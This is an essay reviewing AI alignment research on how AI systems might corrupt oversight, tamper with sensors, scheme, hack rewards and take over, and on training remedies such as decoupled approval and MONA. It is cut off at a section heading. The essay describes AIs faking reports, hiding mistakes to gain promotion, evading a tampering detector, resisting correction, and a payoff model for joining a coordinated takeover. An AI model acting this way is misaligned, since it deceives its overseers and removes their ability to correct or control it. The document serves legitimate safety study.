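Christiano published a second story in 2021, in which people are much better at making repairs. He didn't mean it as a forecast. He expected society to handle AI less competently than it does in the story, and the alignment problem to be somewhat easier. He thought the real outcome would probably be better.

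At first, people understand roughly what is going on. AI runs factories and warehouses, helps design new ones, and invests money using complicated forecasts. Soon nobody can explain why one factory design is better than another, so people judge by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

Some of these results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without any matching revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine. People discover these frauds and change the training so that an AI loses reward if anyone later finds a fraud. The AI learns to avoid plans that people will eventually recognise as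 fraudulent. People also use satellites to check what the city's communications report.

People then add more checks by auditing the auditors, recording their emails and putting cameras in their offices. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can capture the tampering. When drones become capable of untraceable theft and kidnapping, new rules and surveillance ensure that someone is held responsible. As far as anyone can tell, these measures work.

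Meanwhile the world becomes harder to understand. Most factories make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives sound well informed only because AI assistants supply their talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. For a time, watchdogs explain why some developments are dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components and can't tell what they are for.

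Finally, detection breaks down, and no report shows it. Machines insert vulnerabilities into some sensors and destroy others. The extra cameras don't help, because machines built and installed them. The machines seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Here the lasting damage to oversight begins when people stop understanding what is happening. No AI has to flatter them to cause this, because the world becomes too fast and complicated for them to follow. Tampering occurs even earlier, in the false accounts and the corrupted communications, but people can still catch it at that stage. At the end, the machines seize the sensors and disempower people in the same operation, so neither step prepares for the other.

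The story therefore supports a broad version of the enabling claim, but gives less support to the idea that manipulation is what damages people's judgement. If people had kept up with what the machines were doing, the training might have gone on producing honest reports, even if its penalties for fraud were teaching the AIs not to get caught, as in Karnofsky's story.

Christiano set the story in a world that goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

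### What would make the loss permanent

A society that had lost control in this way might still recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could prevent recovery in Christiano's 2019 story.

Competition can keep harmful systems in use. A police chief who stops using a biased prediction tool may see reported crime go up and lose the job, even if everyone would be better off without such tools. Lobbying by people who profit from the systems can have the same effect. Facebook, for instance, spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were considering new rules. It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong, since all the measured quantities will be improving and critics may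 have only a vague sense that the world could be better.

People may also become dependent on AI. If researchers announced that using electricity would make the distant future worse, hardly anyone would expect society to give it up. Dependence on AI could be even deeper, because people would probably close many of the medical, law and business schools that taught them how to manage without it. Lastly, the AI systems may oppose being changed. They could persuade people that all is well, or act more directly, for example by cutting funds for research into alternatives.

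The colonisation of New Zealand is probably Clarke's closest precedent. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. Early contact with the British was mostly peaceful. The British offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe was better off trading, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once they were established, the British broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it and went to war.

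The British did deceive the Māori, but competition between tribes had already contributed much to the Māori's loss of control. Of Clarke's mechanisms, ambiguity and persuasion depend on people being unsure or mistaken about what is happening, while competition, lobbying and dependence can stop people from correcting a problem they understand. For example, scientists had reached a consensus by the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to climate change, but a power company that gave up fossil fuels on its own would still have lost out to its rivals. This weakens the case for treating corrupted judgement as the main obstacle to correction.

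In a comment on the essay, AI researcher Rohin Shah said dependence and opposition were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss. Shah also questioned whether AI would make false measurements harder to catch. Clarke had argued that people eventually caught the manipulation of CompStat because they can understand human institutions to some extent, whereas machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that these systems are easier to inspect than human beings, so replacing individual workers with AI needn't make an institution more opaque. Replacing an entire institution with a single system probably would. In the 2021 story, roughly this has happened by the time people can no longer tell what the factories make.

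Warning signs might prompt people to act before it is too late. Clarke is unsure whether rapid progress would make this more likely. Slow changes are easy to ignore, as with climate change, but if progress is too fast, the first clear warning may come when nobody can do anything about it.

### Are these ordinary agency problems?

Economist Robin Hanson wasn't persuaded that any of this was new. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argues that Christiano is describing agency problems, which arise whenever someone (the principal) pays someone else (the agent) to act for them. If the agent knows or does things the principal can't see, the agent may earn extra (an "agency rent") and the principal may get less of what they wanted.

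Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI doubles what people get done, it might also double what they lose to agency problems, and they would still be better off. Hanson reads Christiano as claiming that the losses will outgrow the gains until people are catastrophically worse off, and knows of nothing in the economic literature to support this. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom would be better off if the candidates were cleverer.

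In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Stuart Armstrong answers with historical examples of child rulers. Edward V of England was deposed and probably killed by his protector, Richard III, and the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya lasted 36 days before his main administrator removed him. A commenter pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little unless advisers depose children more often than adults. Armstrong's stronger point is that economists mostly study agents in places where institutions punish serious betrayal. Hanson's argument depends on whether institutions could also detect and punish betrayal by powerful AIs.

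When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the story required enormous agency rents, he said it didn't. AIs would earn ordinary-sized rents, and the main harm would come later, once those rents had given them more influence over the future than people had. Agency models don't cover this later stage. For example, if an employee spends their wages on a gun and shoots their employer, the harm to the employer isn't an agency rent.

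The size of the rents still matters, because AIs that earned almost nothing would probably have little influence. Rents tend to be higher when the work is complex or hard to monitor. But AIs are easy to copy, and competition between them could lower rents. Carlier and Davidson didn't think existing research was enough to determine which effect would be stronger. After searching extensively and talking to specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The results of agency models also depend heavily on their assumptions, so findings about employees may not apply to AI.

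Hanson replied in the comments that people can make this complaint about any theory, and that he had claimed only that those who think AI is radically different should have to argue for it. That seems reasonable. But his own list of things that make agency harder includes information and actions hidden from the principal and from other agents, and in Christiano's 2021 story this problem gets worse as AI improves. A cleverer agent may be no more dangerous if all else is equal, but that condition fails when the principal can no longer follow what the agent is doing.

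Some researchers now use the same economics to study AI that deceives people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals create the usual agency problem of hidden information and conflicting interests. On this view, calling something an agency problem is a reason to study it with economists' tools, but is little help in predicting how severe it will be.

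### Losing control without a deceptive system

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control even if AI advanced gradually and no AI deceived anyone. They call this gradual disempowerment. People can steer economies, cultures and governments partly because these systems depend on people to run them. As AI does more of the work, the systems depend less on people, and people lose some of their ability to keep the systems serving human interests.

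*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this might happen. AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments become efficient bureaucracies run by AI, with little room for democratic participation. Each change makes the others harder to resist.

The process could begin before AI competes with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people who work with AI assistants. If the people with assistants are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from those values while humans still appear to be doing it.

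If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humans could permanently lose control without any judge manipulation or world tampering. Manipulation could speed up the loss, particularly in culture. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' work could ignore them even if every official report were accurate. Better lie detectors and better-protected sensors wouldn't restore the citizens' bargaining power.

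In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, Wiblin raised the objection that humans wouldn't lose any income if they owned the AIs and received the profits. Duvenaud thinks competition could still cause a race to the bottom, even if everyone had an AI that was perfectly aligned with them. Ownership may also be less secure than it looks if the owners depend on institutions they no longer influence.

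*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers such scenarios about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that people could respond to problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be. Other critics expect AI to be aligned well enough that its makers can easily prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements. Voters with honest AI advisers could then see where things were heading and change course.

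These critics assume that well-informed people will be able to act together. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that this is the main point of disagreement, and admits to being unsure about it. Suppose several neighbouring states are in an arms race and each has a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might find cleverer ways to make threats and commitments and still fail to reach a settlement. It isn't clear whether problems like this get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

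Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios underestimate how much people will resist. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down, such as protest, political organisation and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so serious upheaval could come before the most advanced AI does. The history of technology gives this some support, though it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Christiano also expects popular demands for reform, but thinks they will be poorly directed because most people will have only a vague sense of what has gone wrong.

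## Influence-seeking systems and the point of no recovery

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a more sudden loss of control, in which some AI systems turn out to be influence-seeking. They behave in ways that gain and keep power over later events, whatever their final goal. Christiano compares them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread and can take over a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back. He uses "influence" to cover more than persuasion, and in the comments he gives control of the military as a central example.

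### Why training might keep influence-seekers

Training tries out a huge number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that pursues what its developers intended may score well, but so will one that seeks influence, provided it models the world well enough, because developers will give it more work and access if it performs well. If both get the same score, training won't favour the policy the developers intended.

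Developers can't solve this just by giving more influence to the systems that seem to behave best, because seeming to behave well then becomes the best way to gain influence. If a company promotes whichever of its ten AI assistants draws the fewest complaints, an honest assistant that draws complaints by reporting its mistakes will lose the promotion to an influence-seeker that hides its own. Christiano warns that careless testing can make the problem worse, since an influence-seeker will exploit whatever standard the test applies.

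Hiding mistakes to win a promotion is judge manipulation. It can lead to tampering even if the overseers remain as good as ever at spotting faults, because the promotion gives a dangerous system access to things it can later tamper with.

### Immune systems

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seeker. An outside auditor can catch a dishonest bookkeeper by understanding accounts better, or by checking entries the bookkeeper doesn't expect anyone to check. But a bookkeeper who knows which entries the auditor samples can keep those clean and steal elsewhere, and one with enough standing in the firm may get to choose the next auditor.

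Influence-seeking AI systems that can outthink the oversight meant to suppress them can avoid detection, and may go on to compromise that oversight. If they are more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the oversight. But the AI that does this work comes out of the same kind of training, so it may seek influence too.

On this account, the overseers can lose their advantage before anyone deceives them, because the AI gets better at the game. Christiano made a related point about his 2021 story, in which the world becomes too complicated for people to follow. He thought people who still understood enough to prevent the story's falsified reports would probably also understand enough to avoid treachery by influence-seekers, though he wasn't certain.

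In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects AI to watch over AI even if things go well, so this arrangement isn't necessarily a bad sign. His optimistic scenarios also reach a point where AI systems acting together could take over, but in those scenarios they don't try, and people have good reason to be confident that they won't.

### When good behaviour stops paying

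Early on, influence-seekers are useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners and give policy advice reasonable enough that people ask for more. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a police system starts seizing resources and resists being switched off. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might have prompted a larger response.

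Correcting the small failures may make the systems behave well or, as in Karnofsky's story, only teach them not to get caught. Christiano thinks either is possible. He doubts that people would see a steady progression from flattery to false logs to takeover, because they would catch the intermediate failures and train them away. The growth claim, that a system which manipulates its judges tends to learn tampering later, is therefore hard to check by watching systems in use.

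Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Before this point, an influence-seeker that misbehaves loses its influence. Afterwards, it may gain more by controlling what follows a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that would probably be the first time recovery was impossible. A few systems go wrong and create conditions that other systems never met in training, so more go wrong, and frightened people make further mistakes. The failure might also happen without a visible catastrophe. Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

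In a comment on *What failure looks like*, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He argued that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought coordination seemed difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

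In his talk, Christiano compares the situation to a revolt, which can settle in either of two ways. Each system may behave because it expects the others to crush a rebellion, or each may join because it expects the others to join. Some made-up numbers show how one can tip into the other. Let cooperation be worth 1 to a system, a successful takeover 3 to those who join it, and a failed one −5. If the system thinks a takeover would succeed with probability $p$, joining pays when

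$$3p - 5(1-p) > 1$$

or when $p$ is above 0.75. Ngo's objection shows up as a higher threshold. A system that already gets 2.5 from cooperating won't join unless $p$ is above about 0.94. But if a war makes it harder for people to punish failed attempts, so that failure is worth only −1, the threshold for the ordinary system falls to 0.5. Each system that joins also raises $p$ for the rest, so a few early defections could bring in systems that would never have started a revolt.

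By this stage, what the overseers believe hardly matters, because they may see exactly what is happening and have no way to stop it. Manipulation may have helped the influence-seekers gain their positions, but competition could also have put them there. Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general terms but be unsure how large it is, and reducing it may be expensive.

One reader who later reread the essay found it too vague, and became less confident in its scenario as a result. The essay doesn't say what the automated systems would be doing during the collapse, or whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be permanent. The complaint seems fair, because the scenario depends on a point of no recovery but gives people little help in telling how close they are to it.

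### Three ways a system might generalize

Whether a system needs to corrupt human oversight depends partly on its goal. In notes to his 2021 story, Christiano describes three ways a trained system might generalize to new situations. It might keep trying to make things look good to people, as the machines do in the story. It might try to secure its own score. Or it might have some other goal and do well in training only to gain power to use later, which researchers often call scheming. Christiano says what each would have to do to the sensors. The last column below is an inference from his descriptions.

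| What the system pursues | Must it corrupt sensors? | Must it manipulate judges first? |
|---|---|---|
| Things looking good to people | Yes, all those that could reveal a problem | No, since corrupting the sensors misleads people at the same time |
| Its own score | Only the machinery that supplies its own score | No, though misled people would be slower to take the machinery back |
| Another goal, for which it waits | No, it only has to stop people from taking back what it controls | Usually, because people must misjudge its goal |

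Extra sensors help most in the first case, because the system has to defeat all of them. Christiano expects the other two kinds of failure to happen somewhat earlier and thinks adding or strengthening sensors would do much less to prevent them.

In the second case, a system might seize its own computer for thirty seconds just to give itself a high score. Christiano thinks small failures like this could be very useful evidence, as long as developers don't simply train them away. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives further reasons to think such systems are safer than schemers. People can often satisfy them with few resources. One copy would report another if that raised its own score. Most of them can't wait for a better opportunity, so people will probably notice some misbehaviour before it becomes dangerous. But a sufficiently capable score-seeker might take over,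 because that could become the most reliable way to protect its score.

In the near term, Redwood Research worries more about "Potemkin work", meaning work that looks good but isn't. A score-seeking AI tries to do well only in ways that people might check, and AI safety research is hard to check. Developers could get safety plans that look excellent but are unsound, and rely on them when building more powerful systems. This supports the claim that corrupting oversight enables later tampering, though the AI that misleads the judges and the AI that later tampers with the world may be different systems.

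The third case comes closest to making judge manipulation necessary. People who knew that a system was waiting for a chance to take power would be unlikely to give it any, unless they were desperate to keep up with a rival. But the deception can be limited to the system's intentions. Every log may be accurate, all the system's work may be good, and the overseers may be as alert as ever to faults elsewhere. Scheming therefore requires only that people misjudge those intentions for long enough, not the lasting damage to their judgement that makes the general argument strongest.

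### From reward hacking to power-seeking

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how a single system might move from pleasing its judges to seeking power. They imagine a highly capable model, trained with human feedback, that develops situational awareness. This is the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as how developers train it and what behaviour they are looking for. The model can then hack its reward selectively, behaving as intended except where it predicts that supervisors won't notice. Something similar happened in a 2001 experiment with much simpler systems. Digital organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, and they stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

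The model also acquires goals that its developers didn't intend, and Ngo and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. If supervisors often give rewards based on false beliefs, the model may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. It may instead become fixated on the feedback mechanism, such as the number that a supervisor records. Selective reward hacking could encourage this fixation, but the fixation could also arise under supervisors who never made a mistake, because interfering with the mechanism can earn a high score under any reward function. Lastly, many useful tasks involve acquiring resources, so training may reinforce resource acquisition until it becomes a goal in itself.

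Any one of these might be enough to cause power-seeking. Reward hacking comes before power-seeking in this account, but it is only one possible cause, so a model whose judges were never fooled could still learn to seek resources.

The last stage depends on how far ahead the model plans. Suppose its goal favours action A, while training rewards action B. A short-sighted model does A, and training changes it until it does B. A far-sighted model does B from the start, because it predicts that doing A would get it changed. Training then has nothing to correct, and the model can do A once training is over. Its high scores also make people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it. Ngo and colleagues expect the good behaviour to last only while the model thinks its overseers are in control, which leads to Karnofsky's King Lear problem. At Christiano's point of no recovery, that condition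 stops holding for many systems at once.

Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts are still abstract or informal. They also assume, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins. If developers kept training a model after deployment, they would still have some chance of correcting it, and the model would have less reason to change its behaviour at deployment.

### How often would training produce influence-seekers?

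Christiano wrote in 2019 that he didn't know. His reason for fear is that a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. A theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, which Ngo and colleagues cite, gives this some mathematical support. It defines the power of a state $s$ as its average value across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R(s)\right]$$

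where $V_R(s)$ is how much reward an agent can expect to get from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. Having money in the bank is a high-power state in this sense, because it helps with most things someone might want. The theorem shows that if you pick a reward function at random, the best policy for it will tend to move towards high-power states. But developers don't pick reward functions at random, and the theorem doesn't say which goals a system will learn from the ones they do pick.

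Christiano was partly reassured because training changes policies gradually, so a system may be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But he thought that if the system's conception of its goal is still imperfect at that point, a little more influence-seeking may raise the score just as much as a slightly better conception would. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it. In his talk he put the probability of failures of this general kind in the tens of percent.

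In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes a related assumption, that reinforcement learning produces systems that care about reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. If those computations were about rubbish, the robot will come to care about rubbish. It may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but by then it has no reason to want the button pressed.

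Turner thinks training can select for reward without producing reward optimizers. If selecting for something always produced agents that optimize for it, evolution would have made people care only about passing on their genes, but people care about many other things. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

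This argument is strongest against the second of Christiano's three generalizations, in which the system secures its own score, and weaker against scheming. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope says the AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. The robot could likewise seek influence in order to tidy up.

Christiano replied to Turner that a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. This applies wherever the reward differs from the task, as it does whenever a judge can be fooled. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), an experimental study, likewise predicts that more reinforcement learning will produce more reward-seeking, because tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost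 any reward function. Turner also did not analyse pretrained language models in the essay. Turner has since conceded that these models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still thinks ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts the competing predictions into one framework. Score-seekers, schemers and patchworks of narrower motives can all get the highest possible score, so developers can't tell from the score which one they have. When the reward is flawed, a system with the motives developers intended scores slightly lower than any of these. Other factors therefore determine which motives training produces. Many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely, but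 scheming takes extra reasoning, which training may discourage. Many current models also finish training without trying some of the reward hacks that would have raised their scores, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the framework leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

Developers can try to distinguish reward-seekers from schemers before release by, for example, credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even though this shows developers what to fix, while a schemer that wants to be deployed should refuse. The test can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave the more competent schemers, which is Christiano's worry about rewarding systems that seem nice. Schemers won't always pass, though, because they have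 to distinguish real opportunities from traps, and one that guesses wrong may reveal itself.

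## The reply that the two incentives can be removed separately

Setting traps for a model can reveal behavior that training has already produced. Another line of research tries to change training so that it doesn't reward corrupting an overseer or a sensor. If one change to training removes the incentive to tamper and a different change removes the incentive to manipulate judges, developers could deal with either failure without first solving the other. Researchers have partly shown that this is possible, though the incentives they separate don't quite match the distinction between manipulating judges and tampering with the world.

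### How to draw an incentive

The main tool here is the causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Take the bookkeeper again, and suppose the owner pays a bonus that depends on how good the accounts look:

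$$\text{decision}\to\text{ledger}\to\text{owner's opinion}\to\text{bonus}$$

The ledger and the owner's opinion both lie on a path from the bookkeeper's decision to the bonus, so the bookkeeper can have an incentive to influence either. The decision also affects the office electricity bill, because falsifying the books means working late. But no arrow runs from the bill to the bonus, so the bookkeeper has no incentive to change the bill, even though it may well go up. An incentive in this sense is a reason to cause something, and an agent's decision can also have effects that the agent has no reason to cause.

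Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. If no path runs through a node, the agent can't raise its score by way of that node, whatever the numbers are. A path only makes an incentive possible. If the owner pays the same bonus every month, for example, the bookkeeper gains nothing by altering the ledger. Likewise, an agent whose reward function already gives everything the top score has no reason to rewrite it.

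Diagrams therefore support the reply better than the argument it answers, because they can show that a redesigned system has no incentive to corrupt its judges, but not that an ordinary system will corrupt them. The proof also depends on the diagram being accurate, since leaving out an arrow may make an incentive seem absent when it exists.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function or its human feedback from tampering with the information the function receives, and they apply these diagrams to both. Their running example shows why the two kinds of tampering need different remedies.

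An agent moves around a small grid, pushing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At time $t$ the agent receives

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each setting $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. The agent starts with the wrong settings, which reward rocks. If it visits the tile where the user stands, the user corrects them. Two other tiles hold the settings themselves, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. An ordinary agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, turns both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

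One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_k$ stands for the settings at time $k$, the agent at that time maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the grid at time $t$. Flipping a setting now gains nothing, because the agent scores the resulting future by the old settings.

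This isn't quite enough, because an agent that foresees a change in its settings also foresees that it will later work towards something else, and it can prevent this by avoiding the user. In the grid, such an agent leaves the settings alone but avoids being corrected. Designers can remove this second incentive by having the agent plan as though it would always follow its present settings, even though it won't. The agent then neither changes the settings nor avoids the user.

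The proof assumes, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people could inspect it, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it would cooperate. A practical drawback is that an agent concerned only with its present settings may leave itself unable to pursue the next ones, for example by wedging every diamond into a corner while it is still collecting rocks.

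Another remedy is to treat the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. If the agent trusts the user, it goes to the user's tile as soon as it can. Its only incentive concerning the feedback is to make it more informative, though Everitt and colleagues note that this could include interrogating the user by force. Their proof also relies on a diagram with no arrow leading into what the user wants. If an AI can change people's wishes, the diagram needs that arrow, and the proof no longer holds.

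In a second version of the grid, nobody can change the settings, but the reward function is based only on a view of four tiles near the agent. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view. It can fill the view with four fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward. Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't help here, because that function counts the fake diamonds as real.

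One remedy for this problem is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and seen, so that a trip to the picture tile counts against it. In the grid, a suitable function rewards the agent only for going one step up and one step right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues concede that this isn't practical, since designers who could write such a function could program the behaviour directly. A more promising remedy is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the world. An agent that has put up the pictures knows there are no diamonds behind them. But if the reward function misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can earn reward through them.

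Designers can use both kinds of remedy at once, but neither kind removes the incentive that the other is meant to remove. For example, a reward based on the agent's history can't protect the reward function, because the original function can no longer penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it.

This is good evidence that incentives can be removed separately, but the categories don't match the distinction between manipulating judges and tampering with the world. Talking a user into a bad correction and rewriting the settings in a file both count as tampering with the reward function, but only the first involves a judge.

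### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues consider an agent that can influence all its sources of feedback. Their example is a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and may learn to change the user into someone easier to satisfy.

Their remedy, decoupled approval, separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to adjust only the probability of the rated action.

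Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that moment. If the overseer rates the action the agent takes, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. With decoupling, the overseer instead rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. If the agent tampers half the time, this adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5.

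The general proof works the same way. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's honest rating of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. On average, training moves the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right]$$

The $c$ drops out because it depends on the action the agent took, which is independent of $k$, and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is zero.

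The researchers tested this in REALab's simulated 3D world, where an agent collects apples. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval ratings in place of a person.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
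| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to the same level. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%, still above 6%.

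Much of the fall came before decoupling, when the researchers replaced long-run reward with approval of one action at a time. The agents in the third row mostly gathered apples, and tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't seek them out.

The penalty for detected tampering did no good. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. It still had the original incentive to tamper, and now it also had an incentive to avoid detection.

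The proof depends on the assumption that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Flattery that puts a rater in a good mood may work roughly like this, but convincing a rater that flattery is good for people raises the ratings of flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume that the overseer's honest ratings are accurate, even though the overseer has to rate actions without seeing their results.

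It's also hard to see how decoupling would help with a chatbot. A person has to read an answer to rate it, so asking someone to rate a flattering answer exposes them to the flattery. Decoupling protects feedback from an agent's actions elsewhere much better than it protects people from being influenced by what they are rating.

### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), the approval-based method from Farquhar and colleagues, relies on short-sightedness instead of decoupling. Short-sightedness had already helped the apple-gathering agents.

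It also relies on a distinction between two kinds of reward hack. In a single-step hack, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, it follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two of its steps to earn a high total reward, because no one step is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. A chatbot that flatters a user in one answer commits a single-step hack.

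Farquhar and colleagues don't try to prevent the first kind. They want to turn the problem of multi-step hacks into that of single-step hacks, which they think is easier because a single action gives an AI fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes $r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$ on average, while MONA maximizes $r^I_i+r^A_i$, where the overseer's forecast $r^A_i$ replaces all the later rewards.

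The paper's Theorem 3.1 describes what this does to the agent's incentives. In the diagram, an action affects the current state $s_i$, each state affects the next, and each state produces a reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning every reward counts, so there is a path from the present action to any later reward $r_j$:

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j$$

The agent can therefore have an incentive to control every state and reward along the way. Under MONA, the agent chooses $a_i$ to maximize only the present reward and approval. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from them to anything the agent is maximizing at that step. By the theorem, the agent can have an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but has none to control anything later.

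The theorem shows only that present incentives are possible, for the reason Everitt and colleagues give, but it proves that later incentives are absent. That proof requires the approval to be a forecast, because approval based on outcomes would add an arrow from later states to the approval.

### Weak tests and a blocked camera

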